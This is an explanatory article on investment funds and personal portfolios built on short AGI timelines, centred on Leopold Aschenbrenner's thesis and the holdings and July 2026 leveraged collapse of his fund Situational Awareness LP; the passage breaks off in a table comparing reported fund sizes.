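# Investment funds and personal portfolios built on short AGI timelines

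## What does it mean to invest on a short AGI timeline?

Investing on a short AGI timeline means choosing investments based on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive within a few years. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A timeline is an estimate of when it will arrive, usually a spread of probabilities over many years. Most savers and fund managers have no AGI timeline, or a long one, and hold a broad mix of shares and bonds on the assumption that the coming decades will resemble the past ones. Some people with short timelines instead own shares in chip makers and power companies, options on those shares, or stakes in frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models.

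### How widely timelines differ

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics and because there was evidence that it was already speeding up research inside the labs. Three days before Patel's essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted even faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

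Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether better software alone can set off runaway progress. In that scenario, AI does research that improves AI without adding chips, the improved AI does that research better, and the cycle produces many tenfold gains before it peters out. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040.

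Larger panels give even later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these answers gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, 2047. The panel answered before the mathematical results that changed Patel's view.

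Different definitions of AGI explain part of the gap. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Other forecasters consider only a single occupation, such as AI research, so they predict earlier dates.

Forecasters also change their minds often. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that quarter. Anyone who had bought shares based on these forecasts would have had to decide whether to sell, and then whether to buy again, within two years.

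### The thesis of 2024

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for investing on a short AGI timeline in his essay series *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*. OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund alongside the essays, as The New Atlantis recounted in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

Aschenbrenner argued for the date in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He compared two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 of 2019 and GPT-4 of 2023, and likened the improvement to the jump from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He attributed it to more computing power and better algorithms, which he combined into a measure called effective compute. This had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the two models, and each component was growing by about half an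 order of magnitude a year. He expected another 3 to 6 orders in the four years after GPT-4. His best guess was 5, somewhat above the 4 that the two trend rates alone would give. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which meant giving models tools, memory and time to think, so that chatbots became more like a remote colleague. He concluded that a second jump of the same size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

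Aschenbrenner said his forecast had large error bars, since developers might run out of text to train on and the trends might break. He also argued that the 2020s were unusual, because spending on a single computing cluster can rise from millions of dollars to a trillion only once before further increases strain the whole economy, and chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. If this surge did not produce AGI by the early 2030s, he expected progress to be slow after that. An investor who accepts this argument should expect the boom in AI building either to pay off by the early 2030s or to slow.

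The most useful chapter for investors, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, projects what the trend would cost. Aschenbrenner described the figures as rough and back-of-the-envelope.

| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power the cluster needs | World AI investment that year | AI's power use as a share of US electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion | 1–2% |
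| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion | 100% |

This money goes into the AI supply chain, the businesses that AI depends on. According to one estimate Aschenbrenner cited, about $40 of every $100 spent on a large cluster buys the main processors and $13 buys networking equipment from Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. The other $47 covers costs such as buildings, cooling and electricity.

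He expected electricity to be the tightest constraint. US generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, and a large nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He proposed natural gas, estimating that some 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants would run a 100-gigawatt cluster. In chip making, he expected less trouble with ordinary processor manufacturing than with the fast memory that AI processors need and the packaging that joins memory to processor. Sellers of scarce parts can raise prices, so an investor who believes the table has reason to look beyond Nvidia to memory makers, turbine makers and owners of power plants. The think tank CSIS has since called electricity "the significant binding constraint on AI progress" in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling on American Innovation*.

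Aschenbrenner also argued that share prices did not yet reflect the boom, which he called "not even close to fully priced in". He wrote that bank analysts were assuming Nvidia would take in perhaps $120–130 billion in 2025, and he thought it obvious that the figure would exceed $200 billion. In May 2026, the blogger Philipp Dubach reviewed the forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the calls about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, while most of the political prescriptions had made no progress. The forecast of AGI by 2027 has another year to run.

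### Three beliefs behind one purchase

An investor might buy shares in a company that makes memory chips for AI because they believe that AGI is near and that the company will soon supply the machines that do the work of salaried staff. Aschenbrenner compared the size of this opportunity with the tens of trillions of dollars that white-collar workers earn each year.

The same buyer may have no view on AGI and expect only that spending on AI will keep rising, which would give a memory maker customers whether or not AGI follows. Aschenbrenner made this case too. If a third of the 350 million people who pay for Microsoft Office paid another $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect about $140 billion a year, and the add-on would need only models well short of AGI. He noted that the chip maker AMD, which had far less faith in AGI than he did, was forecasting a $400 billion market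 for AI processors by 2027. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview that AI infrastructure had made up most of US economic growth at the end of 2025.

The buyer may instead be betting that other investors will come to expect AGI soon. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, saw what was coming, and that "the world will wake up". When it does, newcomers will bid up shares that early believers already own. Suppose a share will be worth $280 if AGI comes soon and $80 if it does not. Investors who put the chance of AGI coming soon at 10% should pay about $100 for it. If they raise the chance to 30%, the price should rise to $140, and the early owner can sell for a 40% gain even if nobody ever builds AGI.

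Aschenbrenner held all three beliefs, but any one of them could be true without the others. If Kokotajlo is right about software, labs could reach AGI largely on the chips they already have, without trillions of dollars of new turbines and factories. Spending could climb for years because AI products are useful, yet never lead to AGI. Investors can also become more enthusiastic than either AGI progress or spending justifies, and then the $140 share falls back to $100.

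### How the bets work

Hedge funds hold much of the professional money in these trades. They pool money from institutions and wealthy people, and their managers have more freedom than those of ordinary funds to borrow, bet on falling prices and concentrate on a few holdings. Many managers charge a yearly fee plus a share of the profits. At the traditional rates of 2% of assets and 20% of profits, a $100 million fund that gains $30 million pays its manager about $8 million.

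Leverage means borrowing to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts, the brokerage accounts that allow such borrowing, gives an example. An investor buys a $50 share with $25 of cash and $25 borrowed from the broker. If the share rises to $75, the investor makes a 100% gain on the cash, compared with 50% for a buyer who paid in full. If it falls to $15, the buyer who paid in full loses 70%, while the borrower loses everything and still owes $10, plus interest.

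The lender will usually step in before that happens with a margin call, a demand for more collateral after the assets have fallen in value. In the bulletin's example, an investor buys $16,000 of shares with $8,000 borrowed. The shares drop to $12,000, which leaves the investor a stake of $4,000. If the broker requires a stake of 40% of the shares' value, or $4,800, it calls for $800 more. Under that rule, a fall of about 17% is enough to trigger a call. The broker may raise the requirement without warning and may sell the shares without consulting their owner. A borrower whose forecast for 2030 is correct can therefore still lose everything in 2026.

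A short position gains when a price falls. The investor borrows a share, sells it for $100, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price has dropped to $70, the investor keeps $30. If it has risen to $250, the investor loses $150, and the potential loss has no upper limit. *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*, from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, explains that shorting requires a margin account, so short sellers also face margin calls. Shorting lets an investor bet against companies that AI might displace. It also lets an investor bet that one part of the supply chain will do better than another. For example, an investor who holds $100 of memory shares and shorts $100 of other chip makers' shares makes $15 if the memory shares fall 10% and the others fall 25%.

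Options add a deadline to the bet. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set day, and a put option is the right to sell one. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a one-year call at $120 costs $5. If the share reaches $160 by the end of the year, the option is worth $40, eight times its cost, while the share itself has gained 60%. If the share never passes $120, a buyer who holds the option to the end loses the whole $5. US options normally come in contracts of 100 shares, so this one costs $500 and has a notional value, the value of the shares it covers, of $10,000. The buyer cannot lose more than the $500 and never receives a margin call on it. But an investor who is right about AGI can still lose the $500 if the market takes more than a year to react.

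Outsiders see some of these positions through Form 13F. Managers who control at least $100 million of certain securities, mainly shares traded on US exchanges, must file it with the SEC within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Filings for holdings on 30 September 2026 were due by 16 November. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), the form lists the name of each holding, the number of shares and their market value at the quarter's end, and labels puts and calls. It leaves out short positions and shares listed only abroad.

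The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A loan at 5% when lenders expect prices to rise 3% a year has a real rate of about 2%. AGI expectations can raise this rate because people who think they will soon be far richer, or who fear they will not survive, have less reason to save. When people save less, borrowing becomes more expensive. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centres also push the rate up. An investor who expects all this can bet on rising rates without owning technology shares.

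### Who makes these bets

Funds such as Aschenbrenner's invest other people's money and can use every instrument above. Their clients can withdraw money and their lenders can call in loans, so a bad quarter may matter more to the funds than the year AGI arrives.

Private savers invest mostly their own money through ordinary brokerage and retirement accounts, and only they see their results. A short timeline raises questions for them that a fund manager can ignore, such as whether to save for a retirement thirty years away.

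Some donors who worry about AI own AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means investing so as to have more money to give in the worlds where their cause needs it most. Suppose a donor who funds AI safety research holds $100,000 of AI shares that would triple in value if AI advanced rapidly and halve if it stalled. The donor would have $300,000 to give if the danger were pressing and $50,000 if it were not. A donor who thinks money does far more good in the dangerous world might choose these shares even over a portfolio with a higher average return.

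## What do the funds that bet on imminent AGI own?

Situational Awareness LP, the hedge fund that Aschenbrenner named after his essays, is the best-known investor betting on a short timeline. The fund's website mentions neither AGI nor a date. There, the fund describes itself as a global equity investor focused on AI and says it expects AI to be "the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade". Aschenbrenner's personal website describes it as an AGI-focused investment firm. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, the Fortune reporter Goldman (2025) quoted a client who had asked Aschenbrenner why he was not starting a venture capital fund to buy stakes in young private companies. Aschenbrenner answered that AGI would affect the global economy so much that an investor could fully profit from it only in the world's most liquid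 markets.

### How Situational Awareness grew

The fund opened in September 2024 with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who once worked at a hedge fund, became director of research and co-manager of the portfolio. The blogger kiankyars (2026), who rebuilt the fund's history from its regulatory filings, found that it took its first client money that November and set a minimum investment of $5 million. The main fund had raised $998 million from 65 investors by September 2025 and $1.76 billion from 93 by March 2026. A spokesperson told Goldman that the clients included company founders, endowments and the investment offices of rich families, and that Aschenbrenner had invested almost all of his own wealth.

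Many clients agreed to leave their money in the fund for years, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, called this a rare commitment for hedge fund clients. The lock-up suits a forecast that may take years to come true, because clients cannot withdraw after a bad quarter and force the manager to sell. The lock-up does not prevent margin calls from the fund's main brokers, which in March 2026 were Goldman Sachs and Bank of America.

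The fund lost money early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model and investors sold AI shares. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman thought the sell-off was an overreaction and bought more. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and roughly 200% over the whole year. By the end of May 2026 it had gained about another 270%, bringing the total since launch to more than 1,000%, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. These figures are consistent, since a 200% gain followed by a 270% gain turns $1 into $11.10. But most of them come from unnamed people, and the fund's first audit covers only the period to December 2025.

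These gains, far more than new deposits, took the fund from a few hundred million dollars to more than $20 billion by June 2026. Later reports put the peak much higher, and *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) gave it as $45 billion. At the end of July, Aschenbrenner told clients that the fund had lost 67% that month but was still up 80% for the year, so it must have stood at about 5.5 times its January value at the end of June. Roytburg reported that $10 billion remained, which implies about $30 billion at the end of June if nobody added or withdrew money. The $45 billion may have been a brief peak between month-ends, or it may include something besides clients' capital.

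### What each holding assumes about AI

Form 13F shows only part of this portfolio. Manuel (2026), in *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, lists every line the fund reported for 31 March 2026. Excluding options, the fund reported $3.86 billion of shares. Adding up the lines by type of business gives 37% of this for eight companies that grew out of bitcoin mining or hosting miners, 27% for power and energy companies, 19% for the storage maker SanDisk, and 14% for the cloud company CoreWeave.

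**Bitcoin miners.** Miners run warehouses of computers that use large amounts of electricity to earn cryptocurrency. They already have sites with large power connections, which the builder of a new AI data centre may wait years to get. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, reported that large miners were turning their sites into hosts for AI computing. An investor in these companies assumes that power connections will stay scarce and that converting a site costs less than building a new one.

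Core Scientific is the clearest case, because the fund bought enough of it to have to file a Schedule 13D, a form for investors who pass 5% of a company. Situational Awareness' *SCHEDULE 13D* (2025) disclosed a 5.8% stake that had cost $213 million. Two months later, Situational Awareness' *SCHEDULE 13D/A* (2025) put the stake at 9.4% and the cost at $362 million. In both filings, the fund said it bought the shares because they were undervalued and an attractive investment opportunity. CoreWeave had announced in July 2025 that it would buy Core Scientific, so the fund's return also depended on whether the takeover went through and on what terms. The fund bought 2.3 million Core Scientific shares on 14 October at about $19.07 each. By the end of December they were worth about $14.56 each, nearly a quarter less.

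**Power.** The fund's first 13F, for the end of 2024, had six holdings. Three of them, the electricity producers Vistra, Talen and Constellation, made up 43% of its value. By the end of 2025 the fund had sold all three, and its largest shareholding was Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells generate electricity on the customer's own site. Both choices follow from Aschenbrenner's argument that electricity would be the tightest constraint on AI, but an investor in Vistra expects existing power plants to earn more, while an investor in Bloom expects data-centre builders to stop waiting for the grid. The fund sold 36% of its Bloom holding in the first quarter of 2026, but the share price rose so much that the remaining stake was worth $879 million at the end of the quarter, slightly more than the whole stake had been worth at the start.

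**AI cloud companies.** CoreWeave rents out computing power to companies that develop or use AI. Situational Awareness reported a $45 million stake in March 2025, none in June, and $563 million in September. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave shares and call options made up 22% of the fund's reported total. The investment depends on AI companies continuing to rent computers instead of building their own, at prices that cover what CoreWeave paid for them. CoreWeave could still do badly if AGI arrived soon but came mainly through the software gains that Kokotajlo expects. The fund also invested in two private companies, the cloud provider Fluidstack and the chip start-up MatX.

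**Memory and storage.** AI processors need fast memory chips to feed them data, and data centres need storage to hold it. The fund bought shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, in late 2024, but these never appeared on Form 13F because they trade in Seoul. Its reported stake in SanDisk grew from $13 million in September 2025 to $724 million in March 2026.

The fund made its largest purchases next. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) cites CNBC's finding that the fund had more than $11 billion in SanDisk and Micron, another memory maker, on 30 June. Both shares had more than tripled in three months, but price rises alone would have taken the shares and call options the fund held in March from $1.5 billion to only about $5.4 billion. The fund must also have at least doubled its position.

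These holdings are a bet that data centres will keep needing more memory than factories can make. In the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, Micron's gross margin was 84.9%, so it kept about $85 of every $100 in sales after production costs. Its customers had promised to spend at least $100 billion, and SanDisk's had promised at least $93.9 billion. Such contracts would soften a fall in demand. But new factories, or AI models that need less memory, could end the shortage and shrink Micron's margin without changing when AGI arrives.

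**Short positions.** The fund also bets against companies that AI may hurt. These positions come closest to a bet that AI will do people's jobs, and outsiders know the least about them. Goldman reported in 2025 that the fund offset its holdings with short positions in industries that could lag behind, and TBPN Digest described the short positions as smaller than the main bets. The filings show only one clear example, put options on 500,000 shares of Infosys, an Indian company that supplies programmers and other IT staff to businesses. If AI writes most software, Infosys's clients will need fewer of those people. The value of the shares under option fell from $8.9 million to $6.8 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the shares made up 0.05% of the reported total. The size of any bets against software companies is unknown.

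**Anthropic.** The fund joined Anthropic's February 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $61.5 billion. By June 2026 the stake made up about 20% of the portfolio, according to Hedgeweek's account of the Journal report. Micron and Bloom can profit whichever lab leads, but Anthropic's shareholders need the company to stay near the front and earn more from its models than it spends training and running them. The stake is also harder to sell than listed shares. Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of it in July, but the sale fell through.

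The fund could have made some of its profits without forecasting AGI. From March to December 2025 it held call options on 20.2 million Intel shares, while Intel's share price rose by more than 60%. The US government bought a stake in Intel, and Nvidia then invested $5 billion. Either could have wanted an American chip manufacturer to survive for reasons unrelated to AGI.

### Why $13.7 billion was not the size of the fund

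The filing for 31 March 2026 became public on 18 May and drew wide attention because the reported total had risen from $5.5 billion to $13.7 billion. Almost none of that increase was money invested in shares. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP Q1 2026 13F-HR Holdings* separates out the options, which made up 71.8% of the total. The comparison below combines its figures with those that kiankyars compiled for earlier quarters.

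| Holdings on | Reported total | Shares | Options, at notional value | Largest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion | none | Marvell shares |
| 31 March 2025 | $1.01 billion | $0.55 billion | $0.46 billion | Intel calls |
| 30 June 2025 | $2.12 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.02 billion | Puts on a chip-sector fund |
| 30 September 2025 | $4.14 billion | $2.24 billion | $1.90 billion | Intel calls |
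| 31 December 2025 | $5.52 billion | $3.91 billion | $1.60 billion | Bloom Energy shares |
| 31 March 2026 | $13.68 billion | $3.86 billion | $9.82 billion | Puts on a chip-sector fund |

Between December and March, the value of the shares fell slightly while the headline total rose 148%. The increase came almost entirely from options, which managers report on Form 13F at notional value, regardless of what they cost. If the $8.46 billion of puts cost 5% of their notional value, the fund paid $423 million for them and could have lost no more than that. Managers do not have to report what they paid or when the options expire, so outsiders cannot work out the real figure.

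The total also includes opposing positions. The fund held puts covering $584 million of Micron shares and calls covering $422 million. These add about $1 billion to the total, although a rise in Micron's price would make the calls more valuable and the puts less valuable.

About $7.4 billion of the $8.46 billion in puts covered chip companies, the equipment maker ASML and a fund that holds chip shares. The total also included $1.07 billion of puts on Oracle, which sells software and cloud computing, and smaller amounts on Infosys and on Corning, a glass and optical-fibre maker, so the many accounts that described it all as a bet against chip companies were not quite accurate. Form 13F does not show whether the puts were insurance for the rest of the portfolio or a bet that chip shares would fall.

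The $13.7 billion isn't a minimum size for the fund either, even though it leaves out SK Hynix and Anthropic. The adviser registration that the fund filed in March is a better guide to its size at the start of 2026. It gave gross assets of $9.28 billion, which include anything bought with borrowed money. Working back from the reported returns and the sums that remained in May and July gives about $5.5 billion of clients' capital at the start of the year, or less if new clients joined in between. On that estimate, the fund was already using a good deal of leverage before its best months.

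Other investors can copy the positions disclosed in these filings. In May, shares in T1 Energy, a solar and battery manufacturer, rose more than 20% in one day after the filing revealed a stake that had been worth $44 million in March. The trading platform Autopilot lets users mirror the fund's disclosed positions. Such buying can raise share prices and make the fund's choices look right for a while, whatever happens to AI.

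The 30 June filing came out in August, too late to guide anyone copying the fund in July. Zhang Yaqi reported in *爆仓前最后一个月，“AI股神”加仓美光、闪迪*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that in the second quarter the fund had cut its bearish options on Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD and bought more shares in memory-chip makers.

By November 2026, after the July crash and the sale of most of its public shares to the hedge fund firm Citadel, the fund held mostly private investments. Its reported holdings had fallen 92% in the third quarter, according to Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, but the whole fund had shrunk much less. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, based on a Financial Times report, put it at more than $10 billion. About $5 billion of that was in Anthropic, a private company, although the fund's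 manager had chosen public markets because they were liquid.

### Other investors with similar holdings

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has made the largest bet by an investor who talks openly about superintelligence. In June 2024 its founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that AI 10,000 times smarter than humans, which he calls artificial superintelligence, would arrive in about ten years. He described bringing it about as his life's purpose. Son's date is later than Aschenbrenner's, but he was predicting something far more capable than an AI that can do a researcher's job.

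Situational Awareness spread its money across the AI supply chain, while SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares, for $5.8 billion in October 2025, to invest in OpenAI. SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round that year. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its total to about $65 billion and its stake to around 13%. The following month it signed a $40 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term financing), due within a year.

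That deadline matters more to SoftBank's position than Son's ten-year forecast, because SoftBank has to repay or refinance the loan on time even if superintelligence is on schedule for the 2030s. OpenAI shares would be easier to sell, or to use as collateral for another loan, if they traded on an exchange. OpenAI took a step towards a listing on 8 June 2026, when it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft of its listing documents, according to the law firm Cravath's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). A confidential filing lets the SEC review the documents before the public sees them.

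Value Aligned Research Advisors, another hedge fund firm that specialises in AI, managed more than $3 billion in August 2025, according to TBPN Digest. Vistra was then one of the three largest holdings at both Value Aligned and Situational Awareness, which had sold its Vistra shares by the end of the year. The overlap suggests that both firms expected data centres to push up electricity prices. The Vistra holding is weak evidence about when Value Aligned expects AGI, since an investor with no opinion on AGI could buy a power company for the same reason.

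Other large holders of Anthropic do not present their stakes as bets on AGI by a particular year. Hedgeweek put the stake of Coatue, a technology investment firm, at $10.5 billion in November 2026, about twice the size of Situational Awareness's. Jane Street, which makes most of its money from high-speed trading, was an early investor in both Anthropic and CoreWeave. It was also a client of Situational Awareness and invested alongside it in MatX and Fluidstack.

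Jane Street therefore owned parts of a lab, a cloud company and the best-known AGI fund without publicly forecasting AGI. These holdings overlapped, because Situational Awareness owned Anthropic and CoreWeave. In July 2026 Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion, partly on its stake in Situational Awareness, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). The firm could absorb the loss because it had earned more than $40 billion in net trading revenue that year.

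### Anthropic's planned listing

Anthropic is preparing to go public at a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Hedgeweek reported on 19 November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to figures from its securities filing in Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The target valuation is about 20 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

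The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of that money will go to the kinds of company in the rest of Situational Awareness's portfolio. Those suppliers need only to be paid, whereas Anthropic's shareholders need the resulting models to earn back the cost.

Most savers have so far been able to own Anthropic only indirectly, such as through shares in Amazon or Google's parent company Alphabet, which are much larger businesses that hold stakes in it. Situational Awareness was closed to anyone without $5 million. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, anyone with a brokerage account could buy them, and traders could bet against the company by shorting them. Broad index funds would also buy them if index providers admit the company, so many people who have never thought about AGI would own a small part of a frontier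 lab.

These buyers would invest at a target valuation about 23 times the one at which Situational Awareness invested in February 2025. For the company's value to multiply by 23 again, it would have to reach about $32 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. Ordinary investors also tend to buy after trading begins, because banks usually allot most shares in a new listing to large institutions. If the price jumps on the first day, those institutions make the gain.

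In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic told prospective buyers that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Investors who don't share that forecast may still want the shares because the company's revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

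Early investors may have to wait several months to sell, since existing shareholders in a new listing commonly agree to a delay. Situational Awareness's largest holding could therefore rise or fall sharply before the fund can sell any of it. But outsiders should find the holding easier to follow once the company is listed, because it would then appear on Form 13F.

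## Why did the best-known AGI fund nearly fail in July 2026?

Situational Awareness nearly failed because it had borrowed to buy a few volatile stocks. When those fell in July, its banks asked for money that the fund could raise quickly only by selling the same stocks. The fund had gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026, but it lost about two-thirds of its value in July. On 30 July it sold most of its listed shares at a discount to repay the banks. Demand for AI was still growing fast that month, and many of the shares began to recover on the day the fund sold them.

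### The July sell-off

AI shares started falling around the end of June. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about huge capital spending and higher borrowing costs. The chip sector had its worst month since 2002, according to Roytburg. SK Hynix and CoreWeave, two of the fund's main holdings, at times traded 50% below their peaks, according to *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (The Daily Upside, 2026).

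The fund also lost money on its short positions in software companies, whose shares rose sharply in July (Kim, *The Big Lesson from the Implosion*, 2026). It had shorted them on the reasoning that AI would eat into the profits of companies that sell software subscriptions, according to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026). But an investor who buys chip shares and shorts software for that reason gains on both positions when people grow more confident about AI, and loses on both when they grow less confident. Suppose a fund holds $100 of chip shares and shorts $50 of software shares. If chips fall 30% and software rises 10%, it loses $30 on the chips and another $5 on the shorts. Bearish options on chip companies would have gained in July, but the fund had cut its options on Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD in the second quarter.

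On Friday 24 July the fund wrote to its clients about the losses. News of the letter spread, and over the next three trading days several of the fund's largest holdings fell 30% or more, according to Kim. The fund had already been selling shares for weeks to meet margin calls. Each sale lowered the price of its remaining shares, which were the banks' collateral, so the banks demanded more collateral.

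Other traders may have made this worse. Roytburg cites a Wall Street Journal report that rivals worked out the fund's holdings and shorted them, expecting that it would have to sell. But in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack*, Bob Sloan, who runs the data firm S3 Partners, said there was no evidence of widespread "predatory trading". Short selling had risen in some of the fund's largest holdings and stayed flat or fallen in others. Sloan blamed large, leveraged positions in shares that many other investors also held. His data would miss some rivals, though, because a trader who already owns SanDisk shares can sell them ahead of a struggling fund without shorting anything.

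By Wednesday 29 July the fund was trying to sell part of its Anthropic stake overnight. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) retells the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction of that night. Anthropic has to approve any transfer of its private shares, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned some. It offered them a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours to decide. They included the venture capital firms Sequoia and Greenoaks and Michael Dell's family office, which invests the Dell family's money. The offer showed potential buyers how much trouble the fund was in. David Mann, who runs another family office with Anthropic shares, concluded from the call that "Aschenbrenner was being forced to sell".

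While the Greenoaks group worked through the night on buying the fund's Anthropic stake, the fund was negotiating with Citadel, a hedge fund firm with about $71 billion, without telling the group. Citadel beat Jane Street and the hedge fund firm Millennium, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel posts strong July gains following acquisition of Situational Awareness equity portfolio*. Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares for at least 10% below their market price. The Daily Upside valued all the listed shares at $16 billion, so a 10% discount on all of them would have cost the fund's clients $1.6 billion. The fund used the cash to repay its lenders, so it no longer needed to sell the Anthropic stake, and that deal fell through.

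Semafor compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had made concentrated bets with borrowed money. Its slower lenders took heavy losses, and some banks tightened their limits afterwards. In July 2026, however, the banks got their money back and the fund's clients bore the losses.

### What clients had left

Aschenbrenner wrote to clients again that Thursday. The fund had lost 67% in July, was still up 80% for the year, and had no borrowing left. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," he wrote, according to Sen and Saini (2026), reporting for Reuters. He meant a loss that clients could never earn back. He compared the month to a bank run and said he was "very optimistic" about the portfolio.

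The performance figures are consistent, allowing for rounding. A client with $100 in the fund on 1 January had $539 at the end of June. Losing 67% of that leaves $178, a gain of 78% since 1 January. The 80% gain in the letter implies a loss of 66.6%, which rounds to 67%.

Clients who arrived later did much worse. The fund was up about 270% for the year at the end of May, so anyone who joined then had lost about half their money by the end of July. Anyone who joined on 1 July had lost two-thirds and would need the fund to triple to break even. The newsletter writer Rupak Ghose made the same point, adding that early investors owed much of their gain to the Anthropic stake.

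### How a 25% fall can erase a fund

If a fund uses $1 of its own capital and $3 of borrowed money to buy $4 of shares, it still owes $3 when the shares fall, so the whole loss comes out of its own $1.

| Fall in share prices | Value of the shares | Loan | Fund's capital | Shares per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $4 |
| 10% | $3.60 | $3.00 | $0.60 | $6 |
| 20% | $3.20 | $3.00 | $0.20 | $16 |
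| 25% | $3.00 | $3.00 | Nothing | – |

Lenders force a fund to sell well before it reaches the last row. Suppose they cap its holdings at $4 of shares per dollar of capital, and the fund starts at that cap. After prices fall 10%, each dollar of capital has shrunk to 60 cents, which can support only $2.40 of shares, so the fund has to sell $1.20 worth, a third of what it holds. If prices then fall another 10%, the capital drops to 36 cents. Share prices are down 19% in total and the fund is down 64%, close to what Situational Awareness lost.

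The fund in this example also can't keep all its shares until prices recover. To stay within the limit, it sells again after the second drop and keeps only $1.44 of shares. If prices then return to where they started, it ends up with about 70 cents. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost nothing.

### Where the accounts conflict

Reporters gave very different figures for the fund's size before the crash. The table compares what each would have left after a 67% loss.

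| Capital before the fall | Source | Left after losing 67% |
|---|---|---|
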